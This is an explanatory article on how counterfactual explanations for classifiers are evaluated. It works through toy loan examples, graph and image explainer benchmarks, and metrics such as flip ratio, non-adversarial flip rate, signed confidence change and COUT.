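# Measuring counterfactual explanations: changing the prediction versus preserving the input's identity

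## What a counterfactual explanation must do, and why its two aims conflict

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input that shows what would have had to be different for a machine-learning model to make another decision. It might be the same loan application with a higher income, or the same portrait with darker hair. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought the idea into machine learning from philosophy, which has a long literature on conditionals about what might have been. Their standard case is a refused loan. The applicant earned £30,000 a year, and the bank would have lent her the money if she had earned £45,000. From this she learns how the model's decision depends on her income and what she might do about it, but nothing about the model's internals, which may include millions of parameters.

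The model in this story is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and pick the class with the highest one. The explained classifier, f, is the one whose decision needs explaining. The original input, x, is the real application, and the counterfactual, x', is its altered version. The target class, y', is the class that x' is supposed to receive, and the explainer is the method that produces x'.

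Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022), in *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*, trained a classifier to predict whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The classifier predicted that one molecule could not. Deleting that molecule's carboxylic acid group gave a similar molecule that the classifier predicted could, so a chemist can conclude that the acid group was the reason for the original prediction. Programs often store a molecule as a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. The nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, so an edit to the molecule is an edit to the graph.

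In both cases, the model must assign the counterfactual to the other class, and the counterfactual must remain the same applicant or recognisably the same molecule, because otherwise we learn nothing about x from the comparison.

### The search for the smallest change

The usual way to make this precise is as a constrained search, which Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write essentially as follows:

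minimise d(x, x') over all x', subject to f(x') = y'

Here d is a distance function, which assigns a number to each pair of inputs and gives zero when they are identical. The counterfactual is the input nearest to x among all those that f assigns to the target class.

Computers find hard conditions like this awkward to optimise, and Wachter and colleagues use a weighted form instead:

minimise over x', maximise over λ: λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

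Here f(x') is the classifier's numerical output and y' is the target output, for instance 1 for approval. The first term penalises the difference between the two, the second penalises distance from the original input, and the weight λ sets the trade-off between these penalties.

A toy example shows what λ does. Suppose a bank's score rises linearly from 0 at an income of £30,000 to 1 at £50,000, the bank approves scores of 0.75 or more, and a raise of £20,000 counts as a distance of 1. If an applicant earns £30,000 and the counterfactual moves her income a fraction u of the way to £50,000, the quantity to minimise is λ(1 − u)² + u. The minimum lies at u = 1 − 1/(2λ), or at u = 0 if λ is one half or less. With λ at 0.5, the explainer returns the application unchanged. With λ at 1, it proposes an income of £40,000, which the bank would still refuse. At 2 it proposes £45,000, the smallest income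 that works, and at 10 it proposes £49,000, which also works but is £4,000 more than she needs. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time until the output is close enough to the target.

The choice of d matters at least as much. Wachter and colleagues demonstrate this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance-exam score and race. They looked for changes that would raise the prediction to the average for a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared differences as the distance, and race restricted to its two valid values, the answer was a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4. Exam scores span a much wider range than grade-point averages, so even a huge jump in grade-point average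 added relatively little to the distance. Once they corrected for each feature's spread, the answer became a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, which a real student could have.

### Properties that come apart

People want counterfactuals to be both valid and plausible, and the 8.4 student is valid but not plausible. Validity means only that f gives x' the target class, and an explainer's flip ratio is the share of inputs for which it achieves this. Plausibility means that x' looks like real data. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) adds plausibility to the constrained search as a second condition by requiring x' to lie on the data manifold, the thin region of all possible inputs that realistic ones occupy.

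Closeness is a small d(x, x'). The toy bank's £40,000 proposal is closer to the original application than the £45,000 one and isn't valid.

Sparsity means that few features change, and people often confuse it with closeness. Changing only the income on an application to £500,000 is a sparse edit, but the result is very far from the original. If every pixel in a photograph becomes one shade brighter, the result is close to the original, but the edit isn't sparse. Bender and colleagues give an example where the two conflict, using a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest edit that changes the prediction may be a faint scatter of unrelated pixel changes, but they would prefer the explainer to change the mouth decisively and leave everything else alone, because a person can understand that.

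Identity preservation, finally, means that x' still depicts the same individual or object as x. Another of the law students was black, with a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0. Under the corrected distance, with race again restricted to its two values, the nearest counterfactual had an average of 3.4, a score of 33.4 and a different race. It is valid, fairly close and plausible, but it describes someone else. Wachter and colleagues still find it useful, because a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depends on race. It is worthless as advice to the student but may be the most valuable result for an auditor, so how much identity matters depends partly on who is asking.

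An image can also preserve a person's identity but fail another requirement. In *Counterface*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of face pairs that differ in one attribute, such as a beard or sunglasses, and ran a user study on 1,583 of them. In the study, 96.9% of the pairs preserved identity, but only 84.04% met all the requirements for a good counterfactual. At least one pair in eight therefore preserved identity but failed another requirement.

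Papers use "validity" in different senses. For that dataset, Ramesh and colleagues use it to mean that an edit retains the input's identity and adds no unnatural artefacts, and they use "correctness" to mean that the edit produces the intended attribute. In work on graphs, *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives "correctness" as another name for validity in the sense of a changed prediction. For Wellawatte and colleagues, a "valid" molecule is one that obeys the rules of chemical bonding. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define three formal kinds of validity. The weakest, which is the nearest to ordinary usage, requires the class to change when the new feature values are put into the original input. A high "validity" score in a results table could mean any of these,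 depending on the paper's definition.

### Two useless answers

Two useless explainers show the conflict. The first returns x unchanged. It scores perfectly on closeness and sparsity, preserves the input's identity, and gives output that is plausible because x is real data, but it never changes a prediction. The toy bank's explainer did this when λ was too low.

The second explainer ignores x and returns some real member of the target class that f classifies correctly. For the loan, it returns a successful applicant's file, which implies that the woman with £30,000 would have got the money if she had been a 52-year-old surgeon with no debts and a house. The prediction changes every time and every output is plausible, but the two files differ in so many ways that she can't tell which differences mattered. Bender and colleagues make the same objection to picking an arbitrary point on the far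 side of the decision boundary (the surface in input space where f switches from one class to another), because this fails to separate the relevant features from the irrelevant ones.

The second explainer ranks highest if we measure only flips, and the first if we measure only similarity. Real explainers can drift towards the behaviour of either. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) add a step to guard against this. They trace a path from x to an example of the target class, and at intervals they move the end of the path back to the point nearest x that f already assigns to that class. Without this step, they write, the search may collapse back to the input or drift too far into the target region.

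### Why the nearest flip may explain nothing

Using the closest point to x just past the boundary as the counterfactual often works for loan applications, but it usually fails for images, for geometric reasons.

Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per feature, so a 28-by-28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is a point in 784 dimensions. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) discusses two ways of altering such a picture. In one, the change between a six and a five happens at the lower-left stroke, which is also where a person would look. In the other, stray dots around a zero make the classifier label it a five. Both changes flip the prediction. The second produces an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, often by a change that no person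 would notice or find meaningful.

According to Freiesleben, the search tends to find the second kind because training images fill only a tiny part of the 784-dimensional space, and images of different classes lie far apart in it. Everywhere else f has to extrapolate, yet it still assigns one of its ten classes to every point. So a search for a point very near x with a different class will most likely find one unlike anything f was trained on, where f's prediction is unreliable.

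Simple arithmetic suggests how small such a change can be. If a classifier adds up pixel values with weights of magnitude about 0.5, changing each of 784 pixels by 0.01 in the direction that helps moves the total by almost 4, though no pixel has visibly changed. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples arise because classifiers are nearly linear in this way. On a rival account, which Freiesleben also reports, adversarial changes rely on patterns that do predict the class in the training data but that people don't use. If that is right, an adversarial example in a sense accurately explains the classifier, but in terms people don't understand.

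Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples solve the same optimisation problem. Wachter and colleagues already called the adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They hoped that a better distance function and the requirement that x' come from a possible world would distinguish the two. Browne and Swift reject both proposals. Sparse distances don't help enough, since in most cases changing a single pixel is enough to make an image classifier err. The possible-world requirement doesn't exclude adversarial images either, since they can be printed and still fool classifiers through a cheap camera. In their view, the difference is whether the altered features mean anything to people, as income does and a pixel doesn't. Freiesleben replies that there is also a formal difference, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be.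 A classifier that never erred would have counterfactuals (such as a three redrawn until it really is a nine) but no adversarial examples.

I find Freiesleben's distinction the most useful one for measurement, because it shows what the flip leaves out.

An adversarial portrait flips the classifier's prediction, is extremely close to the original, and still shows the same person. It gets perfect scores on both of the simplest measurements, even though the viewer learns nothing from it.

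### Further into the target class

One remedy is to edit a compressed code for the input instead of its pixels. A network called an encoder turns the input into this code, a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder turns a code back into an input. The space of all possible codes is called the latent space. In a well-trained latent space, neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar-looking pictures, so an explainer that searches among codes is more likely to produce something that looks like a photograph.

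This helps less than one might expect. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) tried a plain gradient search in a latent space, taking repeated small steps in whichever direction most raised the target class's score, and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. The changes became meaningful only after they added a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. Bender and colleagues likewise warn that the smallest change that flips the prediction may still be adversarial, even if it stays on the data manifold. Zaher and colleagues think the right distance measure can solve the problem, and base theirs on the internal features of networks that resist adversarial changes. In their own tests, their method beat earlier latent-space methods on three image datasets, which is encouraging but doesn't settle Browne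 and Swift's objection in general.

The other remedy is to move x' further into the target class. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires that realistic images immediately around x' also be classified as the target class, which rules out an isolated pocket just across the boundary. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) notes that more plausible counterfactuals have to move further into the target class than minimum-distance ones. The further x' moves, the less of x it may preserve. A woman's serious face can be changed into a convincing smiling one and still be recognizably hers. Farid and colleagues also turn a Birman cat into an American pit bull, and a convincing pit bull can't be the same animal as the cat. At most, the explainer can keep the pose and the background.

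The conflict also appears in measurements. In Farid and colleagues' comparison of image explainers, methods that flipped more predictions generally produced counterfactuals less similar to the original, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between flip ratio and similarity. For graphs, *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found that GCFExplainer kept perfect validity on real datasets by making much larger edits, while CF² made small edits and often failed to flip the prediction. In *CLEAR*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) locate the conflict within the generation process, where the step that restores a natural image and the step that pushes towards the target class can point in opposite directions.

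The severity of the conflict depends on the classifier as well as the explainer. *Counterfactual Training* changes how the classifier learns so that its counterfactuals are more plausible. On most datasets, the average distance to them unexpectedly fell. Validity also mostly fell when the search was limited to a fixed number of steps. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026), two classifiers of handwritten digits differed in accuracy by only 0.01, but the rate at which a search flipped their predictions differed by 65 percentage points.

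## The flip ratio: how often the prediction changes

The flip ratio is the simplest measure of validity. For N original inputs, where x'ᵢ is the counterfactual for the i-th input and y'ᵢ is its target class,

flip ratio = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x'ᵢ) = y'ᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 if it is false. The flip ratio depends only on the class that f predicts, so a counterfactual that barely crosses the decision boundary counts as much as one that f assigns to the target class with near certainty.

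The flip ratio's formula leaves several decisions open, and each can change the result. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) complain in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* that papers on graph explainers use the same names for different quantities.

### Ten refused loans

Suppose the toy bank's classifier can approve an applicant, refuse them, or refer the case to a loan officer. It refused ten applicants, and for each one an explainer tried twice to find a counterfactual that the classifier approves. Eight of the refusals were right, because those applicants would have defaulted, but applicants I and J would have repaid.

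| Applicant | Was the refusal right? | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | approve | approve |
| B | yes | approve | refuse |
| C | yes | approve (refuse after rounding) | refuse |
| D | yes | refer | approve |
| E | yes | refer | refuse |
| F | yes | refuse | refuse |
| G | yes | no output | no output |
| H | yes | no output | no output |
| I | no | approve | approve |
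| J | no | approve | refer |

The first counterfactual for C lists 2.6 dependent children. The classifier approves that application but refuses the same one with three children.

| Way of counting | Flips | Flip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, "approve" only, all ten applicants | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |
| Same, but "refer" also counts | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Same as the first row, but either attempt may succeed | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
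| Same as the first row, but without G and H | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Same as the first row, but only for correct refusals | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |
| Same as the first row, but after rounding | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |

Changing several decisions at once widens the range. On the same explainer outputs, the strictest combination gives a flip ratio of 2/8, or 0.25, and the most generous gives 7/8, or 0.88.

Some of these decisions depend on what the explanation is for. The applicant wants an approval, but an auditor looking for the cause of the refusal may accept any other prediction. Leaving out misclassified inputs is reasonable when studying how a classifier gets things right, but people often want an explanation most when it was wrong. With more than two classes, the choice of target class also matters. During training, *Counterfactual Training* picks it at random from the classes that f did not predict, so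 a search that starts from a handwritten 4 must sometimes reach a 0 rather than the more similar 9.

Leaving out failed outputs is harder to defend. An earlier paper, *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025), edited drug-like molecules to bring their logP, a measure of how much a molecule prefers oily surroundings to water, into a desirable range. Its explainer adds random noise to a molecule, then removes it step by step while steering towards the target. The paper computed the success rate only among outputs that obeyed the rules of chemical bonding. With little noise, 32% of those outputs reached the range, and with a lot of noise, 50% did. But the paper also reports that the share of outputs that obeyed the rules fell from 59% to 16%. If we count the broken molecules as failures, the success rates become 0.59 × 0.32 = 0.19 and 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.08, so adding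 more noise cuts the success rate by more than half. The target here was a calculated property, not a classifier's decision, but the same arithmetic applies to flips.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Bechtoldt and Bender generated ten outputs for each molecule. If each attempt independently had a 19% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed for 88% of molecules. Real attempts aren't independent, since some molecules are harder than others. Still, a table is hard to interpret if it doesn't give the number of attempts. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* allows two attempts per image and scores the one with the higher target-class probability under f. This helps some explainers more than others. DAE, one of the explainers it compares, has only one direction of change for each classifier, so its second attempt repeats the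 first.

### The search budget

Most explainers search in steps, so their flip ratio depends on the number and size of the steps allowed. The original toy bank approved anyone earning at least £45,000. A search that adds £1,000 per step needs 15 steps for the applicant on £30,000. If we stop it after ten, it succeeds for applicants who start at £35,000 or more and fails for everyone who starts lower. With £5,000 steps, the search needs only three for the applicant on £30,000, but it proposes £48,000 to an applicant on £43,000, who needed only £45,000.

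*Counterfactual Training* makes this dependence explicit by treating a counterfactual as finished only if the probability of the target class reaches a set threshold within T steps. A high threshold lowers the ratio, as does a small T. With ten classes, f may predict the target class with a probability of only 0.3, which counts as a flip under the formula above but fails a threshold of 0.5.

For an explainer that works by adding and removing noise, the flip ratio also depends on the number of noise steps. In their 2025 paper, Bechtoldt and Bender gave such an explainer small planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines, and asked for a version with one edge fewer. Among the outputs that were connected and still planar, 5% had the right number of edges after one step of noise, 67% after five, 96% after ten and 100% after fifty.

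Explainers that preserve more of the input may need more search steps to change the prediction. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, edit only the region of a photograph that matters most for its original class. They compute how each number in the image's latent code should change to raise the target class's score, then set every change outside that region to zero. The remaining changes point less than 90 degrees away from the full change, so they still raise the score, but each step raises it less and the search needs more steps. If the classifier is linear, all the numbers in the code matter equally, and the region holds a quarter of them, the search needs four times as many steps of the same size. A benchmark that gives every explainer the same number of steps therefore puts this one at a disadvantage for leaving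 the background unchanged.

The flip ratio also depends on the explainer's stopping rule. SCE, an image explainer by Bender and colleagues, checks f after every step and stops once the prediction flips. ACE, an older image explainer, usually runs for a fixed number of steps and then restores parts of the original image. Restoring those parts could undo a flip, so a fair count has to use the image the explainer returns.

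A budget limit can also produce different flip ratios for explainers that would otherwise have similar ones. Bechtoldt and Bender compared three versions of their newer graph explainer, GDCE-I, which tries increasing amounts of noise until the prediction flips. With a generous limit, all three flipped between 97% and 100% of molecules. But the median number of noise steps at the flip was 11 for one version, 36 for another and 51 for the one they adopted. A limit of 30 steps would have kept more than half of the first version's flips but less than half of the flips from each of the other two.

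### The same explainer on another classifier

A flip ratio depends on both the explainer and the classifier. When papers use different classifiers, a higher ratio in one may therefore be due to a better explainer or to a classifier whose predictions are easier to flip.

Bechtoldt and Bender tried to remove this problem by testing GDCE-I and five published graph explainers under one protocol. They used four datasets. Mutagenicity contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, and Benzene contains molecules labelled by whether they include a benzene ring. PROTEINS contains proteins labelled by whether they are enzymes, and TWITTER represents tweets as networks of words that occur together, labelled by sentiment. For each dataset, they tested every explainer on the same classifier, with the same prepared data, test inputs and random seeds. They first checked that the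 classifier gave identical predictions inside each explainer's own code. They then ran five rounds of 100 graphs per dataset, except on PROTEINS, where they used all 174 test graphs once.

Two of Bechtoldt and Bender's rules concern what counts as a flip. The first is that the counterfactual must be a legal graph. One baseline, UCExplainer, can mark one atom as several elements at once, and another, D4Explainer, measures its flips on graphs whose edges are only partly present. They assign each atom to its strongest element, keep or delete each partial edge, and then run the classifier again. Without this step, an explainer can flip the prediction with an input unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and nobody could build the molecule it proposes.

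The second rule is that the original class is the one the classifier predicted, not the one in the dataset. Using the dataset's label would reward explainers for leaving misclassified inputs unchanged. Suppose the dataset labels a protein as an enzyme and the classifier wrongly predicts "not an enzyme". If the target is the opposite of the dataset's label, the unchanged input already counts as a flip. An explainer that returns every input unchanged would then have a flip ratio equal to the classifier's error rate. The shared classifiers were right on only 63.2% of test graphs in PROTEINS and 64.8% in TWITTER, so this explainer would score about 0.37 and 0.35.

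With both rules in place, the flip ratios were:

| Explainer | Mutagenicity | Benzene | PROTEINS | TWITTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 0.622 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.194 |
| C2Explainer | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.431 | 0.054 |
| XPlore | 0.922 | 0.670 | 0.805 | 0.142 |
| UCExplainer | 0.158 | 0.202 | 0.241 | 0.532 |
| GDCE-I | 0.970 | 0.888 | 0.851 | 0.996 |

D4Explainer flipped 29.0% of graphs in Benzene, 13.2% in PROTEINS and none in TWITTER. GDCE-I has the highest ratio on every dataset, but the order of the others depends heavily on the dataset. UCExplainer has the lowest ratio in the first three columns and the second highest in the last. Four explainers, including D4Explainer, score lower on TWITTER than the do-nothing explainer would under the careless rule.

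To test how much the classifier mattered, Bechtoldt and Bender also ran each baseline with the classifier from its own paper and changed nothing else. On Mutagenicity, switching to the shared classifier lowered C2Explainer's flip ratio from 0.984 to 0.688 and CF²'s from 0.820 to 0.622, though the size of most explainers' edits hardly changed. UCExplainer did better on the shared classifier, and GDCE-I rose from 0.908 to 0.970. C2Explainer therefore had a higher flip ratio than GDCE-I with the original classifiers, but was 28 percentage points lower with the shared one.

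These results call for some caution because Bechtoldt and Bender chose the shared classifier and also built the winning explainer, and a baseline's settings may suit the classifier that its own designers used. But the size of the effect is believable, since the two handwritten-digit classifiers in the previous section differed by far more despite being almost equally accurate. The effect also appears with their own explainer, GDCE-I. Bechtoldt and Bender trained a second shared classifier that also takes the types of chemical bonds into account. On Mutagenicity, it was about as accurate as the first (0.813 versus 0.806), but GDCE-I's flip ratio was 0.770 with the second classifier and 0.970 with the first. On Benzene, the second classifier was easier to flip.

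### Flips that transfer to a second classifier

The flip ratio counts adversarial examples as flips. To filter them out, Bender and colleagues use a surrogate classifier, a second model that they train to imitate f but start from different random weights. A counterfactual will probably flip the surrogate too if it changes something both models learned to rely on, but probably not if it exploits a quirk of f's weights.

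This gives two measures:

non-adversarial rate = (inputs whose counterfactual flips both classifiers) / (inputs whose counterfactual flips f)

non-adversarial flip rate = (inputs whose counterfactual flips both classifiers) / (all inputs attempted)

The non-adversarial flip rate is the flip ratio multiplied by the share of flips that transfer to the surrogate. Bender and colleagues tested several explainers on a smile classifier, using photographs with an added copyright tag that tended to appear with one of the classes. DiME, an explainer based on a diffusion model, flipped 88.5% of predictions, and SCE flipped 94.0%. But only 12.4% of DiME's flips transferred to the surrogate, while all of SCE's did, so the non-adversarial flip rate was about 11% for DiME and 94.0% for SCE.

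Checking whether flips transfer can also reverse a ranking. On PROTEINS, Bechtoldt and Bender found that XPlore flipped more graphs than CF², 0.805 against 0.759. However, 96.2% of CF²'s flips transferred and only 80.7% of XPlore's, so CF² had the higher non-adversarial flip rate, 0.730 against 0.649. GDCE-I still leads at 0.747, but its lead over CF² shrinks to three graphs out of 174, in a single run.

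The non-adversarial rate is misleading on its own because it counts only the graphs that each explainer flipped. On Benzene, D4Explainer's rate was 1.000 and GDCE-I's was 0.966, but D4Explainer flipped only 29.0% of the graphs, while GDCE-I flipped 88.8%. Counted over all inputs, D4Explainer's score is 0.290 and GDCE-I's is 0.858. The graphs that D4Explainer flipped may also have been the easy ones, which would make even the comparison between 1.000 and 0.966 unfair. Comparing the two on graphs that both flipped would be fairer.

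The transfer rate is also unstable when a method flips few images. On Square, a set of artificial images showing a square on a plain background, Bender and colleagues reported that 100% of ACE's flips transferred, but ACE flipped only 3.4% of the images. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* later tested ACE on the same kind of images with four random seeds and a somewhat different protocol, and the transfer rate averaged 58.4%.

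The flip ratio and the non-adversarial rate can move in opposite directions even within one explainer. GDCE-I has a setting for how strongly it steers towards the target class. When Bechtoldt and Bender raised it from 1 to 3 on Mutagenicity, the flip ratio rose from 0.740 to 0.970 and the non-adversarial rate fell from 0.944 to 0.913. At 5, nearly every prediction flipped, and a still smaller share of the flips transferred. Stronger steering was worthwhile up to 3, because the non-adversarial flip rate rose from 0.699 to 0.886.

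A failed transfer doesn't prove that a counterfactual is adversarial, because the surrogate may imitate f poorly in that region. The test may also favor SCE over explainers that use f directly. SCE searches with the help of its own smoothed imitation of f, so its counterfactuals may transfer more easily to another imitation.

### Patterns that fool both classifiers

The more serious problem is an adversarial change that transfers to the surrogate. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* describes the extreme case, a universal adversarial pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data. Such a pattern flips both f and the surrogate, so it scores perfectly on both measures without changing anything a person would recognise. The rival account of adversarial examples that Freiesleben reports would predict this, because two models that learn from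 similar data can pick up the same predictive patterns. The first paper adds that the second useless explainer of the previous section, which returns a typical member of the target class every time, also gets a perfect non-adversarial flip rate.

The paper's experiments suggest that something like this happens in practice. It tests explainers on a classifier that detects blond hair, trained on portraits in which hair colour almost always went together with the person's sex. SCE scored 96.5% on both non-adversarial rate and non-adversarial flip rate. Yet in sixteen randomly chosen portraits, it often flipped the prediction by painting masks and textures that don't belong on a real face. The paper's own explainer, DiDAE, scored only 82.7% and 58.9%, although its edits usually looked like ordinary photographs with a different hair colour or sex. The paper attributes the low score to the classifier's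 reliance on both features. When DiDAE changes only one, the two give conflicting evidence and the outcome is close to chance. If that is right, some of DiDAE's failures come from changing one thing at a time, which is normally a virtue in an explanation.

The proposed remedy is to check whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. The procedure begins with a classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as the person's sex in place of hair colour. A teacher, who may be a person or a classifier trained without the shortcut, looks at each counterfactual that flipped the prediction. If the edit changed only the shortcut, the image goes into the training data with its original label, and the classifier learns from it that the shortcut doesn't determine the class. After retraining, the paper measures accuracy on real images that were not used in training, averaged over all combinations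 of class and shortcut:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

An improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 is a gain of 50%, since it removes half of the errors. On the blond-hair task, DiDAE's counterfactuals gave an average gain of 35.5% over four runs and SCE's gave 23.4% in a single run, the reverse of their order on the surrogate checks. On Square, SCE stayed ahead, with a gain of 90.6% against DiDAE's 77.0%.

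The paper considers the evidence in a fixed order, starting with gain, then unfiltered random examples and plots of how far each edit moved the real feature and the shortcut. The surrogate measures come last, as conditions that a good explainer should meet but that don't show it is good. This order favours DiDAE on the blond-hair task, but the criticism also applies to earlier work by the paper's first author, Sidney Bender, who helped introduce both the surrogate measures and SCE.

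Looking at random examples takes little effort and seems like an obvious improvement. Gain is harder to interpret. SCE achieved the second-highest gain on that task, although its masks and textures are the paper's main example of meaningless edits. The paper argues that gain is immune to such edits because a classifier learns nothing useful from them, so either many of SCE's edits were meaningful or the immunity is incomplete. Gain also depends on much besides the explainer. In one run on the blond-hair task, DiDAE's gain was 32.7% with a teacher that judged every image. It fell to 20.9% when the teacher judged whole groups of similar edits at once, and rose to 70.6% when the procedure repaired a simpler kind of classifier. Measuring gain also requires a known shortcut, a teacher and a round of retraining, which many users of explanations don't have. The paper calls gain coarse and dependent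 on the teacher, and leaves to future work a study in which people judge unfiltered counterfactuals without knowing which explainer made them.

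## Signed change in confidence: how far the prediction moves

The flip ratio counts each counterfactual as a success or a failure. The signed confidence change measures how far the counterfactual moved the prediction, and in which direction:

Δ = p(y'|x') − p(y'|x)

Here p(y'|x) is the probability that f assigns to the target class for the original input, and p(y'|x') is the probability it assigns to that class for the counterfactual. Δ is positive if the edit moved the prediction towards the target class and negative if it moved the prediction away. It ranges from −1 to 1.

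Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) introduced the explainer ACE in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* and used it on a classifier that labels portraits as smiling or not smiling. ACE's counterfactuals suggested that the classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. The researchers then photographed someone with high cheekbones who wasn't smiling, but the classifier labelled the person as smiling. Red make-up on the cheeks made the classifier more confident in that label. The make-up didn't change the label, so a count of flips would miss its effect, but Δ for "smiling" would be positive.

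### Three edits

Suppose an explainer edits three inputs in a two-class task, where f picks whichever class has a probability above 0.5.

| Edit | Target probability before | Target probability after | Δ | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.51 | +0.02 | yes |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.40 | no |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 | no |

The flip ratio is 1/3 because only edit A counts as a success, even though it hardly changed the classifier's output. Edit B moved the prediction twenty times as far but counts as a failure, as does edit C, which made the target class less likely.

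The mean of Δ is (0.02 + 0.40 − 0.30)/3 = 0.04. Two of the explainer's three edits have a large effect on the classifier, but they nearly cancel out, so the explainer appears to have almost no effect if only the mean is reported.

The mean of the absolute values is (0.02 + 0.40 + 0.30)/3 = 0.24. This shows that the edits have large effects, but it would be the same if edit C had raised the target probability from 0.40 to 0.70, so an explainer that reliably pushed predictions the wrong way could get an excellent score.

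A paper can avoid most of this confusion by also reporting the share of inputs with a negative Δ, which is 1/3 here. Plotting every value is even better.

### The original class, the end point and the raw scores

Some papers measure how much the probability of the original class falls. Papers on graph explainers often call this drop "fidelity". With two classes the drop equals Δ, because whatever one class loses the other gains. With more classes the drop and Δ can differ greatly. Suppose the toy bank's classifier gives an application probabilities of 0.70 for "refuse", 0.20 for "refer" and 0.10 for "approve", and after an edit gives 0.30, 0.58 and 0.12. The original class has lost 0.40, but the target class, "approve", has gained only 0.02. An auditor can conclude that the edited feature mattered to the refusal, but the edit brings the applicant hardly any closer to a loan.

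Another option is to report only the final probability of the new class. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) does this for a classifier that judges whether a photograph is too private to share. The explainer describes the photograph in words, subtracts a concept such as "licence" from the image's encoding, and checks whether the classifier now classifies the image as public. The paper reports the average confidence in the new class over the selected counterfactuals, all of which flipped the prediction.

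For the three edits above, this average would be 0.51, since only edit A flipped the prediction. In a two-class task it can't fall below 0.5, however often the explainer fails. It also ignores the starting point, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.80 counts the same as a rise from 0.05 to 0.80. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how much the edit changed the prediction, though not for someone who only wants to know how confidently the model places the counterfactual in the target class.

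The remaining option is to measure the change in the logits, the raw scores (one per class) that the classifier converts to probabilities. In a two-class task with the usual conversion, the target's logit minus the other class's logit equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the target probability. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.52 adds 0.08 to this difference, and raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 adds 1.12, although Δ is 0.02 in both cases. Probabilities saturate, meaning that they barely move near 0 and 1 even when the logits change a lot. For edits A, B and C, the changes in the logit difference are 0.08, 2.74 and −1.79.

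Using the difference between class logits is important because the target's logit alone can mislead. If an edit adds 5 to every class's logit, the target's logit rises by 5 but every probability stays the same.

### COUT: following the edit step by step

All of these measures compare two end points. COUT, short for counterfactual transition, also takes account of what happens in between. Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, proposed it for images, and Farid and colleagues set out the calculation. First, rank the pixels by how much they differ between x and x'. Then start from x and copy in pixels from x', one batch at a time, beginning with those that changed the most. After T batches, the image is x'. At each step t, record the probabilities that f assigns to the original class y and the target class y' for the partly edited image x⁽ᵗ⁾.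 The average probability of a class c along the way is

A(c) = (1/T) · Σₜ ½ [p(c|x⁽ᵗ⁾) + p(c|x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)], for t from 0 to T − 1

and the score is

COUT = A(y') − A(y)

COUT lies between −1 and 1. It is high when the first few batches are enough to move f to the target class.

Here are two edits in a two-class task, each applied in four batches. They begin and end at the same probabilities.

| | Start | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | COUT |
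|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability, early edit | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Target probability, late edit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 | −0.58 |

Both edits flip the prediction, with a Δ of 0.90 and a final confidence of 0.95. Only COUT distinguishes them. With two classes, COUT equals 2·A(y') − 1, so it is negative whenever the target's average probability over the course of the edit is below one half, even if the edit ends in a confident flip.

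COUT is used because of this sensitivity to the path, since an edit that needs only a few pixels to change the prediction is easier to understand than one that needs them all. But the batches start with the pixels that changed most, and a large change may be irrelevant to f. If an explainer gives a woman a smile and also turns the wall behind her from white to black, the wall goes in first. The intermediate images also mix pixels from two pictures and look unlike anything in the training data, so f's predictions for them may be unreliable.

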